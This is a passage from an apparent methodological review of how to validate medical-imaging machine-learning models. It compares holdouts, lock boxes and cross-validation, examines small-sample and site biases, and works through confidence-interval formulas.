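- A fixed holdout trains on 80% of the development images and scores every configuration on the same remaining 20%.
- A reshuffled holdout draws a new 80/20 split for each configuration.
- Five-fold cross-validation scores each configuration by its average over the same five folds.

A search program proposed 50 configurations in each run, varying the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the artificial distortion of training images and several other settings. Buturović then retrained the network on the entire development set, using the configuration with the highest AUROC, and measured its AUROC on the test images. The main outcome was the absolute difference between these two AUROCs. A small difference means the researcher would have known before testing how good the network was.

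For each condition, he drew five development sets and used five random seeds with each, which gave 25 runs per method. He paired runs that had the same development set and seed. The table shows the average advantage of cross-validation over the fixed holdout for the ResNet-18, a standard network that White and colleagues also used.

| Development images | Reduction in error, radiographs | Gain in test AUROC, radiographs | Reduction in error, skin lesions | Gain in test AUROC, skin lesions |
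| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.051 | 0.109 | 0.007 |
| 300 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.003 |

An improvement of 0.116 is very large on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it isn't surprising. With 100 radiographs, the holdout contains 20 images, of which only four or five show pneumonia, so luck largely determines which of the 50 configurations scores best. Cross-validation compares them on all 23 or so pneumonia cases. The advantage shrinks as the holdout grows, and at 3,000 images it is hardly worth five times the computing.

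The pattern also held for a second network, a vision transformer, where the reduction on radiographs fell from 0.109 at 100 images to 0.011 at 3,000. Across both networks and both collections, cross-validation had the smaller average error in all 24 comparisons with the two holdouts, and 20 of the 24 remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. On a collection of ordinary photographs in 200 classes, with at least 2,000 images for development, all three methods had almost no error.

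Reshuffling gave worse estimates than a fixed holdout in 11 of 12 conditions. A possible explanation, based on the best-of-many formula, is that scores are less correlated when each configuration gets its own validation images, so the winner is more likely to be a configuration that happened to get easy images.

The final networks were usually about equally good. The one large gain, 0.051 for 100 radiographs, is uncertain, because an alternative analysis of the five development sets' averages gave an interval that included zero. This fits the earlier evidence that noisy tuning harms the reported score much more than it harms the choice of configuration.

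Cross-validation needed about five times as many training runs, since each configuration required five networks. Buturović kept the number of configurations equal, not the amount of computing, so the experiment doesn't show what a holdout could achieve with five times as many configurations. Trying more configurations would probably make the holdout score even more optimistic. He ran more than a thousand searches over several weeks on a home-built desktop computer with one graphics card, so computing time is no obstacle to a single search on a few hundred images.

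Buturović advises against setting aside an extra holdout set to detect overfitting during development. He writes that "there is no escaping the impact of a small sample size" by moving images between partitions, and that an extra holdout leaves fewer images for learning the weights. He recommends using all the development data in cross-validation and then retraining the chosen configuration on all of it.

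### What the experiment leaves open

The advice about the extra holdout rests on argument because the experiment didn't test it. None of the three methods had a lock box within the development set, and all the final networks trained on every development image, so the experiment couldn't measure how much performance a network loses when a researcher withholds some of them. The recommended workflow still ends with a test on separate images, so a researcher who has such a test set can follow the advice and keep a lock box. Following the advice conflicts with keeping a lock box only when all the available patients are in the development set.

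Buturović could compare the methods only because he had large test sets, in effect lock boxes, that played no part in training or tuning. The one for radiographs contained four fifths of the collection. He used these sets to show that cross-validation gives better estimates than a small holdout. Supporters of cross-validation can fairly answer that not every study has to repeat this check. If a validation method has proved accurate on large collections, a researcher with 100 scans can rely on it without a large test set.

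That answer assumes the researcher works as Buturović did. He defined the runs in advance, and a program did all the tuning from a fixed list of hyperparameters. Most researchers look at the results and then change something that wasn't on the list.

Suppose a researcher runs nested cross-validation on 500 patients and gets an accuracy of 78%. She looks at the errors, excludes some blurred scans, adds a brain region, runs it again and gets 80%. Each run is properly nested, but she has used their outer scores to choose between them, so the 80% is no longer an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new patients.

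A few such revisions do little harm. With 500 patients and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error of the cross-validated accuracy is roughly 1.8 points. By the best-of-many formula, the highest score among three equally good versions would be too high by about 0.5 points if the scores correlate at 0.9, and by 1.5 points if they are independent. A lock box of 100 patients has a standard error of four points and couldn't detect either bias. The critics of lock boxes are right on this point, at least for a researcher who stops after a handful of revisions.

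The danger comes from long, unrecorded searches. *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines* (2016) measured how the score of the best pipeline for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease changed with the number of pipelines compared. The accuracy used to pick the best pipeline rose much faster than that pipeline's accuracy on other data. Accuracy on other data did rise, so the search found better pipelines, but most of the apparent improvement was not real. After months of trial and error with every patient in cross-validation, no untouched patients are left to measure the difference.

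A lock box can also reveal mistakes that resampling repeats, such as the leak that Wen and colleagues created by splitting scans by slice. Repeating that faulty cross-validation twenty more times would have produced a very precise estimate that was still wrong.

A lock box also wastes less data than the critics suggest, because once the researcher has recorded the lock-box score, she can train a final network on all 500 patients with the same settings. The recorded score should, if anything, slightly underestimate that network's performance. But nobody will have tested the network she installs, just as after cross-validation, so she gives up the lock box's advantage of measuring one particular network. And the lock-box patients still played no part in choosing the settings.

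In practice, few researchers carry out cross-validation as its supporters intend. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (2022) reviewed 308 models, 110 of which had a cross-validated score. For just 25 of these, the researchers repeated all selection and tuning within the folds or avoided the need to by choosing the inputs in advance. The same review criticises random splits as a poor use of data, and 84 models relied on one. A reader needs the full code and an honest account of any earlier work to check a nested design, but can largely check a lock box with a dated list of the locked patients and a dated copy of the finished model.

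## The case for more patients and other hospitals

Lock boxes and nested cross-validation both take their test patients from the sample the researcher already has. If that sample is 200 people from one hospital, some researchers think the way it is divided hardly matters. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, writes that the problem of small samples "will not be fixed by better classifiers or cross-validation approaches". He recommends larger samples or preregistered analyses. Researchers who test models at other hospitals say that patients from one hospital share its scanners and referral habits, so even a precise score may not hold elsewhere.

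### Ten points either way

Varoquaux and his colleagues had already found cross-validated accuracies that were ten points off on real brain scans. To understand where such errors come from, he simulated two classes of samples, placed so that a linear SVM would classify 75% of new samples correctly, and compared the SVM's cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. With 100 samples, roughly nine in ten estimates were within about ten points in either direction. With 1,000 samples, that range shrank to about three points.

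By the same standard, 100 coin tosses produce errors of about seven points. Varoquaux attributes the rest to chance differences between trained models and, in real data, to samples that resemble each other, such as several recordings of one person. Researchers often estimate the error from the spread between folds, but in his simulations the resulting intervals were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

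Most brain-imaging studies are about this small. Varoquaux collected the sample sizes of 642 studies from four reviews and a PubMed search, and the median was 89. The 2026 review *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* still lists uncertain cross-validated accuracy among the field's main limitations.

A 2014 Kaggle contest shows how unreliable small test sets are. Contestants tried to recognise schizophrenia from the MRI scans of 144 people. They trained their models on 86 of them, and the organisers scored every entry on two test sets, of 30 and 28 people. The two scores commonly differed by up to about 15 points in either direction. Both scores are noisy, so each is probably closer to the true accuracy than to the other score. If their errors are independent and equal in size, the error of a single score is 15 points divided by √2, or about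 11 points. Varoquaux divides by 2 instead, which understates the error. A study of 150 patients that locks away a fifth of them also has a test set of only 30.

With errors this large, a researcher can easily find a good score in data without any signal. Varoquaux took brain recordings of one person looking at pictures of faces and places, and swapped the labels in every second session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard pipelines, combining an SVM or logistic regression with different amounts of smoothing and different numbers of voxels. Using all 12 sessions, the pipelines scored between 44% and 52%. The best score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. The average over all pipelines also differed between subsets, so part of the 71% came from the particular sessions and not from the choice of pipeline.

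Varoquaux admits that some promising methods he published did not carry over to other data. He now thinks that, at typical sample sizes, the only sound way to compare methods is to test them on several data sets.

### Why small studies report higher accuracies

Chance alone makes scores too low about as often as too high. Published scores are too high on average because researchers and journals prefer good results, and this preference has a larger effect on small studies.

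Suppose models can identify a disease from scans with a true accuracy of 60%, half the participants are ill, and journals publish only studies with accuracies significantly above 50%. A study of 50 people needs an accuracy of 64% (32 correct classifications) to be published. About a third of such studies will reach it, and their average accuracy will be 68%. A study of 500 people needs only 54%, so nearly all such studies will be published, and their average accuracy will be 60%. Readers would think the small studies had better models, although all the models were equally good.

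Varoquaux plotted accuracy against sample size for the studies in the four reviews and found that larger studies typically reported lower accuracies. The depression studies were an exception, but none of them was large.

*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) used a large sample from a competition in which 49 teams tried to recognise depression from brain scans. The teams reached 60% to 65% accuracy on a large independent test set, whereas many small studies had reported 80% or more. Flint and colleagues selected 1,868 of the people scanned, half of them depressed, and trained a linear SVM, which was 61% accurate.

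They then imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 and scoring an SVM on each sample by leave-one-out cross-validation. In a second experiment, they varied only the number of training participants and always tested on 300 others. In a third, they trained one SVM on 1,254 people and varied only the number of test participants. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracies, with standard deviations in brackets.

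| What varied | 20 people | 100 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole study, leave-one-out | 10–95% (15 points) | 35–81% (6 points) |
| Training set only | 32–69% (7 points) | 51–70% (3 points) |
| Test set only | 35–95% (10 points) | 51–79% (4 points) |

An SVM trained on only 20 people never scored above 69% when it was tested on 300 people. The extreme scores came from small test sets. The pattern was the same for 48 other pipelines and for a dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans.

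These results support the call for more patients, but mainly for testing. The SVM stopped improving at about 30 training participants, and Flint and colleagues advise researchers not to discard a model because its training set was small. This probably applies only to simple models. In the stroke-severity study, a neural network needed far more than 30 training patients to outperform linear regression.

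Recent evidence is mixed on whether accuracy still falls as samples grow. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies published since 2020 that tried to recognise Parkinson's disease from scans, voice recordings, gait and other data. The median study had 105 participants. Across the 209 studies with usable figures, sample size and accuracy had a weak rank correlation of −0.22. The correlation was −0.39 for EEG and +0.18 for neuroimaging, but with at most 48 neuroimaging studies, the latter could easily be chance. The neuroimaging studies had a median accuracy of 97%, and many had trained on slices or images without keeping each person's data together. Such leakage can produce near-perfect scores at any sample size, so it could hide a fall in accuracy as samples grow.

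The correlation was −0.38 among studies that used internal cross-validation and practically zero among those with a single hold-out set. Pinto Neto and Pinho consider this consistent with overoptimistic cross-validation in small samples. Sampling noise can't fully explain the difference, since a hold-out set from a small study is noisier than cross-validation on all its patients. Tuning on the validation folds could contribute, but the two groups of studies may differ in other ways. The review also favoured frequently cited papers, so its figures may not represent the whole field.

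Larger samples may also be harder to classify because they contain a wider range of patients and scanners. *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2025) describes two similar autism studies. One reached 79% accuracy with 80 participants, and the other reached 60% with 964 participants from 16 sites. Greater variety and selective publication would both produce such a drop, so this comparison can't distinguish between them.

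### What a lock box from the same hospital can't detect

Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients with a portable machine and everyone else in the radiology department. A network that detects the portable machine will do well on all of that hospital's patients, including those in the lock box. The lock-box score is correct for this hospital, but the network will fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. A larger lock box would only measure performance at the first hospital more precisely.

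Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs to give an early demonstration that a neural network can perform worse on images from hospitals it was not trained on. They trained the network on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on 30,450 radiographs of other patients from the same two institutions, and 0.815 on radiographs from a hospital network in Indiana.

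The first score was so high because the two institutions had very different rates of pneumonia, 34% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. About 91% of radiographs with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. A model that uses only the location where a radiograph was taken, and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score, therefore has an AUROC of about (1 + 0.91 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model. The network's AUROC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone.

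A second network, trained to recognise the institution, identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs, partly because of the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image.

Zech and colleagues then created training samples of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how unevenly the cases were split between the two institutions.

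| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC on other patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the imbalance grew, the network scored higher on held-out patients but lower on the Indiana radiographs. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those radiographs showed pneumonia. The institutions also used different methods to label their radiographs, which may explain part of the gap.

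A network trained at a single hospital can take similar shortcuts. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable radiographs taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%).

Site differences may also explain some of the modest success in recognising depression. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (2024) pooled brain measurements from 5,365 people and reached a balanced accuracy of about 62%. Accuracy fell to about 52%, close to guessing, after the researchers adjusted the measurements to remove differences between sites. The adjustment can also remove some real signal, so site differences may not account for the whole drop.

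### How far scores fall elsewhere

Recent measurements of how much performance drops from internal to external testing vary widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUROC. The 2025 review found a median loss of only about 0.03, but just six studies were eligible, and only four of these reported an AUROC for both tests.

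In their most worrying example, which has no AUROC, a network that looks for neck fractures found 85% of them in internal testing and 86% in a group of older accident victims. But it correctly cleared only 70% of the people without a fracture in the older group, down from 94% internally, so false alarms among people without a fracture were five times as common.

Of the 264 Parkinson's studies, only 20 had any external validation, and ten of these allowed a direct comparison of internal and external performance. Performance was lower on the external data in eight and higher in two. The largest fall was 29 points of accuracy, for a neuroimaging model tested on scans from another data set.

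A network can score lower at another hospital because the cases there are harder to diagnose. *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.953 on internal test data and 0.803 to 0.809 on data from outside. The average AUROC of five radiologists who rated the lesions also fell, from 0.919 to 0.751 in one outside group and 0.670 in the other, so the outside cases were probably harder. Few studies include such a comparison, and without it, readers can't tell whether the score fell for this reason or because the network had learned something peculiar to its own hospital.

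Some external results are no worse than internal ones. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), a review on a rare eye cancer, found three studies with external validation, not all of them based on images. From internal to external testing, the AUROC went from 0.864 to 0.931 in one study, from 0.849 to 0.861 in another and from 0.885 to 0.880 in the third. In *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026), a meta-analysis, the models identified 77% of patients whose tumours had disappeared after treatment in internal tests and 73% in external ones. The external figure could plausibly lie between 61% and 81%, so the difference is not clear evidence of a drop.

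Published comparisons may also understate the problem, because teams with strong models may be more willing to test them elsewhere. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) raises this possibility and reports external validation in only 18.8% of studies.

### Leaving out a hospital or testing on later patients

A researcher with data from several hospitals can measure how much a network depends on those hospitals. In leave-one-site-out cross-validation, each fold is a whole hospital. If there are five hospitals, she trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every hospital has been the test set. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation puts patients from all five hospitals in every fold. If accuracy is 80% with mixed folds and 70% with whole hospitals left out, the network probably relies on something specific to the hospitals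 it trained on.

Tuning can inflate the score on held-out hospitals too, so the researcher has to tune within the training hospitals or lock one hospital's data away until the final test. Five hospitals provide only five examples of how hospitals differ, however many patients each one has.

*Predicting Antidepressant Treatment Response From Cortical Structure on MRI* (2025) compared the two kinds of folds on patients from six cohorts and found similar performance. That is not very reassuring, because the models predicted treatment response poorly and so had little accuracy to lose. Varoquaux cites two studies of brain activity that are more encouraging. In both, models trained on many sites predicted as well at new sites as at familiar ones.

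A hospital without partners can choose its lock box by date. It might develop a network on patients scanned up to 2023 and test it on those scanned later. This shows whether the network still performs well after changes in scanners, protocols and the mix of patients referred. A random lock box doesn't show this because it mixes all the years together. But splitting by date doesn't show how the network would perform at another hospital.

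*MRI Deep Learning for Differentiating Glioblastoma, IDH Wild-type from Central Nervous System Lymphoma* (Moassefi, Decker and colleagues, 2026) combined cross-validation with tests on later patients and on patients from other hospitals. Glioblastoma and lymphoma of the brain can look alike on MRI. Surgeons usually remove a glioblastoma, but a lymphoma calls for a small biopsy and chemotherapy, so mistaking a lymphoma for a glioblastoma can lead to an unnecessary operation that delays treatment.

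For development, they used 146 lymphoma patients diagnosed at the Mayo Clinic between 1998 and the start of 2020, and 146 glioblastoma patients matched to them by age, sex and year of scan. They considered this too few patients for tuning, so they fixed all hyperparameters in advance. They trained one network on all 292 patients and stopped when its training error levelled off. Five-fold cross-validation of the same procedure, repeated five times, gave an AUROC of 0.90.

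They moved on to the test patients only after this result. The first group was the 240 glioblastoma patients left over from the matching. The network scores each patient from 0 (glioblastoma) to 1 (lymphoma), and the median score in this group was 0.02. The main test included 256 glioblastoma and 37 lymphoma patients from the Mayo Clinic, nearly all diagnosed after the start of 2020, and 36 lymphoma patients from the University of Iowa. The AUROC was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.88. An ensemble of 25 networks, each selected on its own validation fold, had a similar AUROC of 0.84.

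The fall from 0.90 to 0.83 is about two standard errors, so chance may account for some of it. Overfitting from tuning is an unlikely cause, because Moassefi and colleagues had not tuned the network. The network would therefore probably have scored close to 0.90 on a lock box drawn at random from the 292 development patients, and the researchers would have had no warning of its lower score on later and outside patients.

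The test provides less evidence about the network's performance at Iowa than about its performance on later patients. Iowa supplied only lymphoma cases, so an AUROC can't be calculated for that hospital alone, and scanner differences could have raised or lowered the combined score. The median rating for lymphomas was 0.92 at Iowa and 1.00 at the Mayo Clinic, which suggests that the network's predictions were less certain for outside scans.

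The network is also far from ready to make the diagnosis alone. At a cut-off that detects 90% of the lymphomas, it would misclassify 53% of the glioblastomas as lymphoma. Moassefi and colleagues tested it on 34 patients with inflammatory lesions that can resemble tumours. The average rating was 0.50, and there was no sign that the network could recognise a disease outside its two categories.

### When outside data are scarce, mixed or few

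For rare diseases, there may be hardly any outside data. The Mayo Clinic is a large referral center, yet Moassefi and colleagues found only 146 suitable lymphoma patients there in 22 years. If journals insisted on hundreds of outside patients, most research on such diseases would be impossible. Moassefi and colleagues argue that small samples make internal validation and several test sets from different periods more important.

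Pooling patients from many hospitals increases the sample but also adds variation between scanners and between the criteria for including patients. Varoquaux accepts this variation because pooling data across sites improved prediction in an autism study, and because a marker specific to one site has little clinical value. The pneumonia experiment shows a more serious risk. Pooling two hospitals with different disease rates gave the network a shortcut that neither hospital's data would have offered alone. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking the same proportion of ill patients from every hospital, though this means discarding some data.

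Some questions can be answered without thousands of participants. *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (2023) responds to a study that had called for samples in the thousands to link brain scans with personal traits. With proper cross-validation, 75 to 500 participants were enough to get replicable results for five of six traits. But all the participants came from the Human Connectome Project, a single high-quality data set, so the study doesn't show whether the results would hold on other scanners.

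A small external test set gives estimates as imprecise as those from a small lock box. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH radiographs alone had an AUROC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.644 to 0.807, wide enough to include a serious failure or a clear improvement. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley et al., 2024) warns that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers. It recommends calculating the required number of patients for each model and setting instead of following a rule of thumb.

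## How precise a score is and how many patients to lock away

Whether a lock box is worthwhile depends partly on how precise its score is and how much accuracy the network loses by training without the locked patients. Simple formulas estimate the score's precision well. Estimating the lost accuracy requires a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with the number of training patients. The precision of a cross-validated score is harder to calculate than either, and the usual shortcut overstates it.

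### Precision and the number of test patients

If a network classifies a share p of n independent test patients correctly, the 95% interval extends about

h = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

in each direction. The table gives this half-width for an accuracy of 85%.

| Test patients | Half-width |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 9.9 points |
| 100 | 7.0 points |
| 150 | 5.7 points |
| 300 | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points |

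Solving for n gives the number of patients needed for a chosen half-width:

n = p(1 − p) · (1.96 / h)².

At 85% accuracy, a half-width of five points takes about 196 patients, three points about 544, and one point about 4,900.

The formula uses the number of test patients rather than their share of the data set, so a rule such as "lock away 20%" makes little sense on its own. Locking away 20% gives a half-width of 11 points in a study of 200 patients and 3.5 points in a study of 2,000.

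### Locking away 100 of 500 patients

In the running example of 500 patients, a lock box of 100 gives a half-width of 7.0 points. Cross-validation tests on all 500, which would give a half-width of 3.1 points if the folds were independent. They aren't, so the true half-width is larger, but cross-validation is still clearly more precise.

In both designs, the networks that produce the final score train on 400 patients. Only the network that goes into use after cross-validation trains on all 500.

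Results from Yagis and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by locking away those 100 patients. On OASIS scans split correctly by patient, their networks were about 12 points more accurate with 200 people than with 34. If accuracy rises by the same amount each time the sample doubles, that is 4.7 points per doubling, and going from 500 patients to 400 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points. The table applies this curve to other lock-box sizes, again at an accuracy of 85%.

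| Patients locked away | Patients left for training | Half-width of the lock-box score | Estimated loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 450 | 9.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 400 | 7.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 150 | 350 | 5.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 300 | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 250 | 250 | 4.4 points | 4.7 points |

A learning curve drawn from two sample sizes is very crude, and 500 patients is well outside its range. Simple models may lose nothing by training on fewer patients. The depression classifier of Flint and colleagues, for example, stopped improving at about 30 training participants. Retraining on all patients after the test also recovers most of the loss. For a lock box of 100 patients, the imprecise score therefore seems a bigger drawback than the lost training data.

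A lock box of this size is also too small to detect ordinary overfitting by tuning. The cross-validated score on the 400 development patients has a standard error of at least 1.8 points, and the lock-box score has a standard error of 3.6 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.8² + 3.6²) = 4.0 points, so the gap must reach about eight points to be statistically significant. Choosing among 40 equally good candidates on 400 patients inflates the score by less than that. The best-of-many formula gives 1.2 points if the candidates' scores correlate at 0.9 and 3.9 points if they are independent. A serious leak, such as the one from splitting scans by slice, would still be obvious.

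### The rarer class decides the precision of an AUROC

The total number of patients can be a misleading guide to the precision of an AUROC. Hanley and McNeil derived an approximate variance for it in 1982. For an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ ill and n₀ healthy patients, it is

variance = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁ · n₀).

Here Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the probability that two random ill patients both rank above one random healthy patient. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the probability that one random ill patient ranks above two random healthy ones. When both groups are fairly large, the variance is close to

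(Q₂ − A²) / n₁ + (Q₁ − A²) / n₀,

so each group contributes its own term, and the smaller group usually contributes most of the total.

The lock box in the cerebral palsy study held 186 infants, but only 19 of them lacked the normal fidgety movements. With an AUROC of 0.77, the first term is 0.0041 and the second is 0.0002. The full formula gives a standard error of 0.065 and a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 0.90, so the test could be weak or very good. The table shows how precise the estimate would have been with a larger lock box and the same AUROC.

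| Infants without fidgety movements | Other infants | Half-width of the AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 167 | 0.128 |
| 19 | 334 | 0.126 |
| 38 | 167 | 0.093 |

Adding 19 affected infants would have narrowed the interval by more than a quarter, while adding 167 healthy ones would have made almost no difference. A half-width of 0.05 would take about 125 affected infants. At the same rate of one affected infant in ten, the lock box would need roughly 1,200 infants, more than the 925 in the whole study.

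In the running example, 30% of patients are ill. At an AUROC of 0.85, a lock box with 30 ill and 70 healthy patients gives a half-width of 0.09. Reducing the half-width to 0.05 takes about 100 ill patients, which is also the minimum that Steyerberg asks for.

### Why the spread between folds is not a standard error

Many papers report a cross-validated score followed by the standard deviation of the fold scores. In the first example of five-fold cross-validation, the accuracies were 78%, 83%, 80%, 76% and 83%, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The standard deviation describes how much the score varies from fold to fold. To get a standard error for the mean, researchers often divide it by √5, which gives 1.4 points.

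The five scores are not independent, because any two of the training sets share 300 of their 400 patients, and each network is tested on patients who helped to train the other four. Dividing by √5 is therefore incorrect. If the 500 patients happen to be unusually easy to classify, all five scores are too high, and you can't tell this from the spread between them.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can fully repair this. Let each patient's error be 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. With n patients in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validated score is

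(1/n) · σ² + ((m − 1)/n) · ω + ((n − m)/n) · γ.

The first quantity, σ², is the variance of one patient's error. The second, ω, is the covariance between the errors of two patients in the same fold, who are tested with the same network. The third, γ, is the covariance between the errors of two patients in different folds, who are tested with networks that share training data.

With 500 patients in five folds, the weights on σ², ω and γ are 0.002, 0.198 and 0.8, so even tiny covariances matter. If ω and γ were each only 0.2% of σ², the variance would double, and the half-width of the confidence interval at 85% accuracy would grow from 3.1 to 4.4 points. A correlation that small is practically impossible to measure in 500 patients.

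The proof only needs to cover squares of the errors and products of two errors, because an unbiased estimator can't use anything else. The average square overestimates σ² by μ², where μ is the expected error, and the average products overestimate ω and γ by the same μ². To match the variance, the estimator has to weight the three averages by 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. The μ² terms cancel only if the weights add up to zero, but these add up to one. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because the new folds contain the same patients.

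The theorem rules out an estimator that is unbiased for every kind of data, but it doesn't imply that every estimate is badly wrong. In simulations with linear regression, Bengio and Grandvalet found that the covariance between folds mattered mostly in small samples when the data were well behaved. When the data contained outliers, it mattered at every sample size they tried, and ignoring the covariances could produce an error as large as the variance itself.

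### Correcting the interval

The most common correction comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. Suppose a researcher has J scores from different splits, each with variance δ, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is

δ · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/J ).

The sample variance S² of the J scores underestimates δ, because it misses the part that the scores share. Its expected value is δ(1 − ρ). Substituting this gives an estimate of the variance of the mean:

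( 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) ) · S².

Since ρ is unknown, Nadeau and Bengio replace it with the share of patients in each test set. With n₁ training and n₂ test patients, the estimate becomes

( 1/J + n₂/n₁ ) · S².

For the five accuracies above, S² is 9.5, and the corrected variance is (1/5 + 100/400) × 9.5 = 4.3. The standard error is therefore 2.1 points instead of 1.4. With only five scores, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, so the result is 80% ± 5.7 points.

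The correction matters more when a researcher repeats the cross-validation many times. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, compares classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, which gives 100 scores. The naive factor is 1/100, while the corrected one is 1/100 + 1/9 = 0.12, so the corrected standard error is 3.5 times as large. Without the correction, a researcher could make the interval as narrow as she liked by reshuffling the same patients.

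Nadeau and Bengio call their substitute for ρ naive and warn that it can overestimate or underestimate the variance. They derived it for repeated random splits, although researchers use it for ordinary folds too. But in their simulations with samples of 300 from a letter-recognition data set, the uncorrected test found a difference where none existed far more often than the intended 10% of the time, while the corrected test did so about 10% of the time or slightly less.

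A second simulation shows how far off uncorrected intervals can be. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, generated data sets with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which were related to the outcome. They fitted a logistic regression that penalises large weights and calculated 90% intervals as if all the cross-validated errors were independent. The intervals missed the model's true error 31% of the time. To miss it only 10% of the time, as intended, they would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide. Bates and colleagues developed a more elaborate resampling scheme that gave roughly correct intervals in many such examples. They call it nested cross-validation, but it is meant for estimating the variance, not for tuning hyperparameters.

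Nadeau and Bengio's correction makes the standard error for five folds 1.5 times as large, and the simulation suggests a factor of 1.6. If factors like these apply to imaging networks, the half-width for cross-validation on all 500 patients is about five points instead of 3.1. This would make cross-validation about as precise as a lock box of 200 patients, and still clearly more precise than a lock box of 100.

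### One network or the procedure that produced it

The lock-box interval allows only for variation due to which patients happen to be in the box, while the cross-validation interval also has to allow for variation due to the choice of training patients and the random starting weights.

A lock-box interval is therefore too narrow when used to describe a method. If the true accuracies of the networks a method produces have a standard deviation of two points, testing one network on 100 patients estimates the method's average accuracy with a standard error of √(3.6² + 2²) = 4.1 points. The interval's half-width is 8.0 points for the method, compared with 7.0 for the network.

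Conversely, a cross-validated score gives little information about whether a particular network turned out better or worse than average. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the input data. Cross-validating on another data set with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes would estimate that model's error just as well. The proof depends on special properties of linear regression, so it doesn't carry over to neural networks. But Bates and colleagues cite earlier work that found only a weak relationship between the two errors for other models too.

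Eve and colleagues separate the error of a score into two parts. One comes from which patients are in the test set and is the same for every network trained on that split. The other comes from which of those patients a particular network gets wrong. Researchers sometimes try to make a score more reliable by training the network on the same split with many random seeds and averaging the results. This reduces only the second part of the error, so the 20 seeds in the stroke study couldn't make up for having only 152 patients in the lock box.

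New splits reduce both parts. With 20% of the data in each test set, Nadeau and Bengio's approximation implies that 20 random splits are worth a test set 4.2 times as large, and that more splits can never raise this above five times. In a simulation by Eve and colleagues, 200 splits were worth a test set 4.8 times as large for a simple linear model and 10 times as large, above that limit, for a small neural network. Networks trained on different patients make different mistakes, which partly cancel when their scores are averaged. The gain therefore applies to the average score of the procedure and not to the score of any single network.

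After three to five splits, a researcher can estimate whether more are worthwhile. For every pair of splits, she takes the patients who were in both test sets and calculates how strongly the two networks' errors on them correlate. She multiplies the average correlation by the share of patients in each test set and calls the result ω (a different quantity from Bengio and Grandvalet's covariance). K splits are then worth a test set about

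K / (1 + (K − 1) · ω)

times as large. If the networks' errors correlate at 0.5 and each test set holds 20% of the patients, ω is 0.1, and 20 splits are worth 6.9 test sets. If the networks all make the same errors, ω is 0.2, and 20 splits are worth only 4.2. The method works for accuracy but not for the AUROC, which can't be divided into one error per patient.

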